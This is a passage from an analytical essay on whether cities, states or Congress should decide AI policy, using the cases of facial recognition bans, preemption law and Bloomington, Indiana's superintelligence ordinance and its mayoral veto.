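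Cities do have some leverage, because training the largest models takes enormous amounts of electricity in buildings that are hard to hide, and developers cannot move that work into basements. If enough places refused permits, construction would slow down. But the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that the country is a long way from that point, and companies could also build abroad. A campaign to slow AI through zoning would also have a democratic problem, because councils would be using the power voters gave them over land to set AI policy.

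### The case for deciding locally

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level of government that can handle it well. It has roots in Catholic social teaching and is now part of European Union law. Where the Union shares a power with its member states, its treaty allows it to act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough and the Union can do better because of the "scale or effects" of the action. American law has no such general rule, but the test is useful. It favours leaving a ban on facial recognition by Boston's own police to Boston, and leaving an AI pause to a higher level of government, because the city can achieve most of what it wants from the ban but not what it would want from a pause.

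The usual American argument comes from Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis dissented, arguing that one state could serve as a laboratory and try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country". He was writing about states, but people often apply the argument to cities.

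The facial recognition bans work fairly well as local experiments. If crimes go unsolved in Boston, other cities can learn from that and keep the software. State legislatures also acted soon after some of the local votes. Massachusetts restricted police searches at the end of 2020, a few months after Boston's ban, and Maine adopted broad limits on government use in 2021, after the vote in its own city of Portland. The local bans may have encouraged this, though the same national campaigns worked at both levels. Experiments are less useful when nobody records the results, which was part of the ACLU of Louisiana's complaint about New Orleans.

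Brandeis's condition about risk to the rest of the country is harder to satisfy with AI, because a city that allows reckless training endangers everyone. Forbidding training doesn't endanger other people, but it doesn't teach them much either, because the city's residents still live in a world where others are building the technology.

Heather Gerken, a law professor, argued in *Dissenting by Deciding* (2005) that people who disagree with the majority can usually only voice their dissent and lose. But a national minority may be a majority in one city, or on one jury or school board, and can govern by its own views there. One of her examples was San Francisco, where officials began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2004. California's Supreme Court cancelled the licences that August, but by then opponents had to argue about thousands of actual marriages.

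Gerken thinks this kind of dissent has an advantage over protest because the dissenters have to make a policy work and take responsibility for it. It is also compatible with national majority rule, since a higher authority can usually overrule the city. Boston's council, for example, showed that a large police department could operate under a facial recognition ban, which a petition could not have done. Residents who worry about superintelligence can't show anything comparable in one city.

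### The case against

When cities decide, people's protection depends on where they are. Boston's police may not request a face search, for example, but neighboring Quincy has no such rule. This variation might be acceptable for parking rules, but many campaigners regard freedom from surveillance as a right, and a right is rather weak if it depends on where a person is. American history gives good reason for this concern, since white officials in the South defended racial segregation as a local matter for generations, and it took federal courts and legislation to end it.

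This objection supports a national minimum more than it supports uniformity. Congress could restrict police facial recognition everywhere and let Boston go further. Some people instead want a national guarantee that police can use every effective tool. They would object to stricter rules in Boston because a crime victim's protection would then also depend on her address.

Spillovers are a stronger objection when a city's decision shifts burdens to others. A city that turns away a data centre but keeps using AI services leaves the noise to another town, though that town has its own council and can also refuse. People have no remedy when a decision affects them but no government responsible for it represents them. If a local ban on AI research delayed a treatment, patients in other states would have no vote in the city and no official of their own who could overrule the ban.

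### Home rule and preemption

The US Constitution does not mention cities. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court treated them as creations of their states, which may enlarge, shrink or abolish them. So a lawyer checking whether a city ban is valid would start with state law.

In some states, courts apply Dillon's Rule, named after John Dillon, a nineteenth-century Iowa judge. It limits a city to the powers the state has expressly given it, those that clearly follow from them, and those it cannot function without. Other states grant home rule, through their constitutions or by statute, which lets a city legislate on local matters without asking for permission each time. The terms vary widely, and many states combine the two approaches. What a city's own police may buy is plainly a local matter, but which AI models a company may train probably is not, though a court would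 have to examine that state's grant of home rule.

A city's power to ban something also depends on whether the state has taken that power back. In November 2014, about 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, chose to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, inside the city. Six months later the state enacted a law that left cities almost no power to prohibit it, and Denton repealed its ban. When a higher level of government's law overrides a local or state law in this way, it is called preemption. Denton's vote had been entirely proper, but the legislature answered to more voters.

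Federal law can also displace city law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Hung (2026) describes the standard types of preemption in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, an article in a Georgetown law journal. In express preemption, Congress states in the law that it overrides state rules. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for other rules. Conflict preemption applies when someone cannot obey both laws, or when the local law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

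Preemption can also set a floor or a ceiling. Hung's example of a floor is the Clean Air Act, under which federal officials set air quality standards, and states write their own plans to meet them and can sometimes exceed them. A ceiling would forbid stricter local rules too.

Even if Congress has not legislated on the subject, a court can strike down a state or local law that discriminates against interstate trade or burdens it excessively. Large effects on outsiders do not by themselves make a law invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. Courts therefore sometimes uphold a law even though its democratic claim over the people who bear its costs is weak.

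### The nuclear freeze

City councils took up a danger to all humanity, nuclear war, long before the current debate over superintelligence. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners took the proposal to local governments, and in March 1982 about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. That November voters approved freeze measures in eight states and rejected one in Arizona.

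None of these votes could bind the president. California's Proposition 12, which passed with about 52% of the vote, only required the governor to send the president a letter. But the votes were better evidence of public opinion than a list of signatures, because opponents could vote too and campaigners had to publish their losses. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not adopt it.

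The two countries never agreed to the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for pushing Ronald Reagan towards arms control. Other historians give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The local votes clearly helped put the subject on the national agenda, but it is much harder to show that they changed the outcome.

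Some campaigners wanted cities to do more than petition. In 1983, voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected a binding ban on nuclear weapons work in the city by roughly three to two. Voters in Oakland, California, approved a similar measure in 1988. The federal government sued, and in 1990 a federal judge struck down the Oakland measure. Oakland's residents were free to tell the federal government that they opposed nuclear weapons, but they could not stop its contractors from working on them.

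### Burma and the limits of a boycott

Massachusetts tried a less direct method in 1996. A new law generally stopped state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, whose military rulers had a terrible human rights record. Several cities had similar rules. The law was meant to put pressure on a foreign government, though it looked like a decision about the state's own purchasing.

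Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions. It banned some aid and authorized the president to prohibit new investment if conditions in Burma got worse, and to suspend sanctions for national security reasons. It also told the president to work with other countries on a common strategy. The federal law did not mention the state's boycott.

The National Foreign Trade Council, which represented companies that traded abroad, sued. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that the Massachusetts law was invalid. David Souter wrote for the Court that the law obstructed what Congress wanted. Congress had let the president tighten or relax federal sanctions as a bargaining tool, but Massachusetts imposed permanent ones that he couldn't lift. The state law also penalised companies for conduct that the federal sanctions allowed. Massachusetts argued that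 Congress had known about the state law and would have said so if it wanted to override it. The Court replied that Congress didn't have to say so, because it could rely on ordinary preemption.

The justices did not decide whether a state may run such a boycott when Congress has passed no sanctions, but their reasoning still suggests a limit for cities. A council that refuses to buy facial recognition is deciding how its own police will work, while one that refused to buy anything from AI companies until they stopped building more powerful models would be closer to Massachusetts in 1996. If Congress had by then given a federal official the power to halt dangerous AI development, a court might well find that the boycott interfered with that power.

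The same reasoning could be fatal to a direct local ban on superintelligence, such as the one that Bloomington's council took up in 2026.

### Congress and the states' AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The provision was part of a large tax and spending bill, which passed 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Laws with criminal penalties were exempt. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

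The Senate's version would have required states to accept the moratorium to receive federal broadband funding. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks on the left and right, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Senators removed the provision on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session, and Donald Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later, Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported.

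The House text also put city laws at risk because it covered any "political subdivision" of a state. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) listed rules in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis against software that helps landlords set rents. Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the opposition, also thought the text would block limits on police use of commercial facial recognition.

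She may have been wrong about the police rules. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court read a federal telecommunications law narrowly and held that it didn't stop Missouri from restricting its own cities. The Court reasoned that it is odd to free a public body from a restriction when the body still depends on the government above it for money and authority. A court might have treated a city's rules for its own police the same way.

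On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to achieve some of the same results by executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but spare laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. So even an administration that wanted a single national standard was prepared to leave states much of the control over land and public agencies. Its main target was state regulation of private AI companies.

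An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has argued this repeatedly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override some state AI laws. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may therefore have influenced the rewrite without preempting the law.

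By 29 November 2026 Congress had not passed a preempting statute. The leading House bill was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As first summarised in July, the bill would stop states and cities from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would preserve rules for the people and organisations that use AI, which should protect Portland's ordinance. After Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor instead, Broadband Breakfast reported. States could then keep laws that protected people more, though somebody would have to decide which laws qualified.

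### Can Congress settle a question by forbidding others to answer it?

Members of Congress answer to the whole country, so Congress has a much better claim than Boston or California to decide how fast companies may build advanced AI. With the 2025 moratorium, Congress would have used that claim but decided little. Hung criticizes the moratorium for naming no federal agency to oversee AI and not replacing the rules it would have blocked, and compares such a law to "jurisdictional eviction."

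Its supporters had the reasonable reply that deciding to leave something unregulated is also a decision. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and barred the states from regulating them, because it wanted competition to set prices. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court described that law as giving airlines a federal right to operate without state control of fares. If Congress had held hearings, concluded that AI companies should decide for themselves how fast to go, and voted on that, the result would have been democratic even if it was foolish, and voters would have known whom to blame after an accident.

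The House fell far short of that in 2025. Members voted on a whole budget bill, which at least one of them did not know contained the moratorium, and they did not have to say whether the companies should be free to build whatever they liked. The moratorium would also have lasted ten years, which is a long time in AI. A later Congress could have repealed it, but until then a state that discovered a new danger could have done little except petition. If Congress had the power to pass the moratorium, it would have been lawful and binding, but it would have settled only who could not make rules.

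The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have taken authority from states and cities, but it gave the federal government duties in return. The commerce secretary could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court. A city council that thought the secretary too cautious or too lax could not act in the secretary's place, but its residents could complain to their members of Congress, who could change the law.

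## What happened when elected bodies took up the pause demand?

The Common Council, the elected legislature of Bloomington, Indiana, has considered three measures against advanced AI, all sponsored by Councilmember Dave Rollo. Bloomington is a university city of about 79,000 people, and no leading AI company has its headquarters there. Rollo withdrew the first measure in July 2023 because it lacked support. The second, a resolution asking for a federal moratorium, passed unanimously in June 2026. The third would have banned superintelligence inside the city. The council passed it on 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, and Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it 15 days later.

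### The resolution Rollo withdrew

The 2023 resolution concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match and then surpass people's mental abilities in every field. Rollo wanted the federal government to halt its development until someone could guarantee that it was aligned with human values and well-being. According to a staff memo (Bloomington Common Council, 2023), the resolution left federal representatives to work out how the moratorium would function.

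About six hours before the council met, its attorney passed on an objection from Indiana University. The university feared unspecified "potential impacts to technology-related research funding", according to *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, a report by the local news site The B Square Bulletin. A vice provost attended the meeting but did not speak. Local business advocates stated their objections more openly. Jen Pearl of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation suggested that the city work with the university's researchers rather than "simply calling for a moratorium".

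Other councilmembers mostly accepted that AI was a legitimate worry, but few were enthusiastic about the resolution. Steve Volan doubted it could influence the state when the state's flagship university opposed it. Jim Sims asked how anyone could align a machine with human values when people had been "pretty damn cruel to each other". After an hour, Rollo probably lacked a majority, and he withdrew the resolution.

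Bloomington's voters had elected neither the university's administrators nor the Future of Life Institute. The university was free to lobby, but it had money at stake, and councilmembers could not weigh the effect on funding because nobody described it. The 2023 debate is also good evidence that expert warnings did not control the council. Rollo's draft cited Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, and the council still declined to act on it.

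### A petition to Washington

Voters elected a new council in November 2023. By June 2026, all four colleagues whose views the Bulletin had reported had left the council. The new council president, Isak Asare, had worked on technology policy at Indiana University and co-written an AI strategy for the city of Stockton, California. Rollo also contacted the university's computing school about his new resolution, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026).

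The new text, Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), urges federal representatives to restrict AGI development unless someone can guarantee that it poses no extinction risk, and to seek international agreements on the same terms. It also calls on other local governments to help develop "shared democratic safeguards". The council told the city clerk to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president. Thomson signed the text.

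The Bloomington Common Council's vote on the petition was 9–0, with no amendments, according to its *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026). The next item that evening was a plan to close Kirkwood, a downtown street, to cars for part of the year. Members amended that plan and passed it 5–4, and the City of Bloomington lists it as vetoed. The council probably agreed more easily on the petition, which concerned human extinction, than on the street closure because the petition imposed no burden on anyone in Bloomington.

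Only a few residents spoke about the AI resolution. One of them, Mark Haggerty, complained that AI was already "eliminating democracy in this country", a different worry from the one in the resolution. A meeting summary on the website Govly mentions presentations from AI safety experts before the vote. If that is right, invited specialists had the most to say, as at Boston's hearing on facial recognition.

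### Where the council got its case

The resolution opens with 18 clauses explaining why the council was acting. The last eight cite open letters, prominent researchers or AI companies. The sources include both Future of Life Institute letters and a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The council also cited Hinton, the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe. None of the 18 clauses mentions anything that happened in Bloomington.

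The experts' letters supplied most of the argument for the council's vote. The vote still wasn't technocratic, because the councilmembers could have refused, as their predecessors did in 2023. The process also helped the letters, because nine elected people are now on record as supporting this text, and voters can hold it against them.

The council did not check its sources very carefully. In the resolution's final clause, it stated that Anthropic had "called for a global pause", citing a news story with a headline to that effect. Anthropic had endorsed only the option to pause. The council also dated the Center for AI Safety's statement to 20 May 2023, but its own footnote gives 30 May.

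The wrong date is trivial, but the mistake about Anthropic matters because it makes it sound as if the company that would have to stop had already agreed. Someone with technical knowledge could have corrected it in a minute, as with the error rates that Boston's councillors garbled. But the resolution's request to Congress does not depend on this claim.

### The November ordinance

Five months later Rollo asked the council to go much further. Ordinance 2026-29 would have banned distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within the city limits. *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) describes this as technology that can improve itself autonomously and is capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence. As the headline suggests, some people ridiculed the idea.

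WBIW, a local radio station, reported in *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that Rollo consulted industry experts on drafting the ordinance. It would have let the city impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor. The station described the ordinance as a temporary measure to make up for the lack of state and federal law, and reported that local leaders hoped other cities and higher legislatures would follow.

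Soon after Rollo introduced the ordinance, the Bulletin published an analysis questioning the city's authority and its ability to enforce a ban. The council then adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance and to address fears that it could affect ordinary AI users (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The council passed the amended version 7–0, with members Sydney Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger absent.

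The ordinance's main weakness, which the amendments could not fix, is that the penalty comes after the violation. Sputnik's *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, puts the fine at $2,500 a day. That figure is plausible because Indiana generally caps a city's fine for a first offence at that amount. But the sum would be trivial to a company able to build superintelligence. And if Rollo is right that such a system could escape human control, a fine imposed after its deployment would be useless.

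Supporters could answer that a ban might still deter a company from offering such a product in Bloomington, and that the real aim was to persuade other governments. But the city had already petitioned those governments in June. Unlike a petition, the ordinance also gave the city a duty to enforce the rule.

### Could 5% of residents keep the ban?

According to Sputnik, repealing the ordinance would require a scientific consensus that the technology was 99.9999% safe and the consent of 95% of the city's residents. This looks like an attempt to put numbers on the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public buy-in.

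This clause may not have survived the council's amendments. Sputnik described it as part of the ordinance the council passed, but the agency also wrote that Bloomington had banned AI in every form, that the council had only seven members, and that the ordinance would become law if the mayor did nothing for 20 days. All three claims are wrong, so the agency may have been reading an early draft.

The clause is only a draft, but it is the most literal attempt to combine expert and public consent in a law. It would be very hard to defend democratically. In a city of 79,000, about 4,000 people could keep the ban in place against the wishes of the other 75,000. If the clause meant 95% of residents, not 95% of those who voted, everyone who didn't vote would count as a vote for the ban. That could be most residents, since fewer than 10% of Boston's residents voted in its 2019 council election.

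The best argument for the clause is that a city can lift a ban it has kept too long, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That is a good reason to make a ban somewhat harder to lift than to impose, for example by requiring two council votes a year apart, or a two-thirds majority followed by a referendum. A 95% rule goes far beyond that, because it lets the most worried 5% of the population keep the ban in place.

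Constitutions also protect some rules against ordinary majorities. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. But adding a rule is as hard as removing one, so a temporary majority can't easily make its preferences permanent. In Bloomington, seven councilmembers could have imposed the ban in one evening. The voters of Portland, Maine, protected their facial recognition ban from the council for five years, but an ordinary majority of voters could have changed it during that time.

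The 99.9999% safety figure means a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and there is no accepted way to measure that for a system that does not exist yet. Whoever certified the figure would be able to block what the city's voters decided.

The clause might not have been legally enforceable anyway. American courts generally hold that a legislature cannot use an ordinary law to stop its successors from repealing it. A later Bloomington council could probably have removed the clause by simple majority. In that case, the usual rules would have governed residents, contrary to what was written in the city's code.

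### The veto and Rollo's reply

Thomson received the ordinance on 9 November and had ten days to sign or veto it. Under Indiana law an ordinance also fails if the mayor does neither, so she could have stopped it without explaining herself, but she published a statement on 19 November. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

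She accepted that the risks of increasingly autonomous AI "deserve serious consideration" but objected to this way of dealing with them. She did not know how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them or what enforcement would require. She worried that officials might have to monitor private digital activity when the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. She also did not want to discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in Bloomington.

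Rollo had tried to answer the economic objection at a council meeting the night before. He said superintelligence "is emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU". He praised Indiana University for AI work that emphasised human oversight and social benefit, and contrasted it with the leading companies' aim of building systems that improve themselves. Askins pointed out that this might not reassure investors, because they would have to rely on the ordinance's wording, and nobody had yet established its technical boundaries.

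The surveillance objection is probably weaker than it sounds. A company that sold access to a superintelligent system would presumably advertise it, and the city could respond to complaints without monitoring anyone's internet traffic. Portland, Oregon, relies on people harmed by facial recognition in shops to sue. But complaints and lawsuits would not catch someone who quietly ran a superintelligent system on rented computers elsewhere, which is one of the biggest worries of people who fear superintelligence.

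Thomson's objection about authority is more serious. Bloomington can legislate on local matters, but it is far from obvious that a product offered nationwide over the internet is one. The June resolution did not have this problem, which helps explain why she could sign it and reject the ordinance without contradicting herself.

The veto does not make the outcome less democratic, because residents elect the mayor as well as the council, and the mayor has to carry out what the council passes. The council could also override the veto with six of its nine votes, and seven members had voted for the ordinance. Its next regular meeting was on 2 December, but no news of an override had emerged by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the council tried. Rollo, who called superintelligence "a deadly risk for everyone" and the race to build it "madness", had told the Bulletin that he was optimistic about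 writing a version that Thomson might sign, and she had welcomed his openness to revisions.

### The cameras Bloomington could switch off

The surveillance protections that Thomson mentioned came out of a dispute over licence plate readers. These cameras photograph the backs of passing cars so that police can search for a particular vehicle. Bloomington got its cameras from Flock Safety. A city inventory lists 11 fixed plate readers, four fixed video cameras and four mobile trailers. The city said the system did not use facial recognition.

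Bloomington's city council voted 9–0 on 4 March 2026 to ask the mayor for a public briefing and detailed information about the Flock camera programme, after hearing from more than 30 speakers, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington city council adopts resolution on Flock license-plate reader cameras*. One speaker held a sign that read "Divest from Flock". Asare told the Indiana Daily Student (2026), the university's student newspaper, that the resolution was meant "to start the process of fact finding". Sarah Owen, who worked for a local refugee organisation, was encouraged that people kept calling it a first step.

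The contract with Flock expired the next day. The mayor did not reveal for six weeks that the city had chosen not to renew it, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington Flock camera contract expired March 5, mayor reveals non-renewal*. By April, protests had gone on for months. That month the police chief, Mike Diekhoff, said his department would stop using the readers within days and was working to end its other Flock contracts, the Indiana Daily Student reported.

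Asare still wanted an ordinance, because he thought cities should decide how to govern such technology "regardless of what happened with Flock." On 14 October the council adopted one that prohibits the use of licence plate readers and third-party surveillance cameras (Indiana Daily Student, *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology*, 2026). Milwaukee's residents have no comparable ordinance on facial recognition.

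The same council passed two technology bans within three weeks. The ban on plate readers was much easier to defend than the one on superintelligence, because the city had signed the contract for the cameras, paid the bills and employed the officers who used them. Officials knew exactly how many cameras there were, and residents could check whether they had come down. The city had no such control over superintelligence and could not inspect the companies trying to build it.

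Public participation also differed. Dozens of people spoke about the plate readers, which residents could see on their streets, and the protests lasted months. Only a few people spoke about the June AI resolution, which relied on evidence from national letters. The plate reader ban therefore has a much better claim to have come from residents. That doesn't make superintelligence the smaller danger, because people tend to organise against things they have already encountered, which is a poor guide to risks that have not yet appeared.

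Even so, the plate reader ban has the usual limits of a city law. Indiana University and Monroe County run similar systems under their own authority, so their cameras can still record drivers in Bloomington.

### A veto in California

State legislatures have more authority over AI companies than cities do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people would use them and might give the public a false sense of security.

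SB 1047 would have let companies keep training more powerful models, so it was not a pause. But the legislators were trying to regulate companies headquartered in the state, which California could realistically have inspected and fined. Newsom's veto was therefore more about whether the rule was good, whereas Thomson doubted that her city could enforce its rule at all.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

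On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The proposal would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

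The definition is much broader than the bill's title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Bloomington's definition included only systems that vastly outperform any human. A regulator could reasonably argue that some AI models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks, and that the permanent ban would therefore apply to them. People who agreed in a poll that superintelligence should wait may not have had a ban on existing products in mind.

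A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to what people who call for a pause fear. But a regulator would have to decide how to test for this ability safely, and companies would dispute the results.

The bill is clearer than most of the open letters about how a pause would end. Development could resume once a regulator existed and had established its rules, and Congress could see whether that had happened. This gives opponents of AI a reason to obstruct the regulator, since refusing to fund it or confirm its leaders would prolong the pause. Still, voters would know which officials were responsible for the delay. A later Congress could also repeal the "permanent" ban like any other law.

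Sanders and Casar answer to voters, so critics cannot dismiss them as self-appointed. But two sponsors cannot decide for Congress. Their September announcement described the legislation as "forthcoming", so they had not yet introduced it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Did the midterms give anyone a mandate?

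Two months after the announcement, Democrats won the midterm elections. The result alone doesn't show that the public approved of a pause. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political theorist Robert Dahl argued that vote totals show who won but not which of the winner's policies voters wanted, or whether they were voting for a policy at all.

The warning applies especially here because Democrats did not share one policy on AI. Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development. Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt a dangerous model but would not pause AI development in general. A vote for a Democratic candidate could not show which approach the voter preferred, and many voters probably cared more about prices or President Trump. Sanders was not up for election.

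The local ballot measures on data centres showed voters' views much more directly than the congressional races did, but they were not about whether companies should stop building more powerful AI. The nuclear freeze campaign had better evidence of public support, because people voted on its specific proposal in 1982.

The election changed who can bring the question to a vote. A new majority chooses committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get hearings. The majority could schedule the Sanders–Casar bill, amend its definition and make every member take a public position. That would be a far better basis for claiming a mandate at the next election than anything voters decided in November 2026.

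Bloomington's councilmembers and mayor were not on the ballot in 2026 either. Their next election is due in 2027, when voters can judge both Rollo's ordinance and Thomson's veto.
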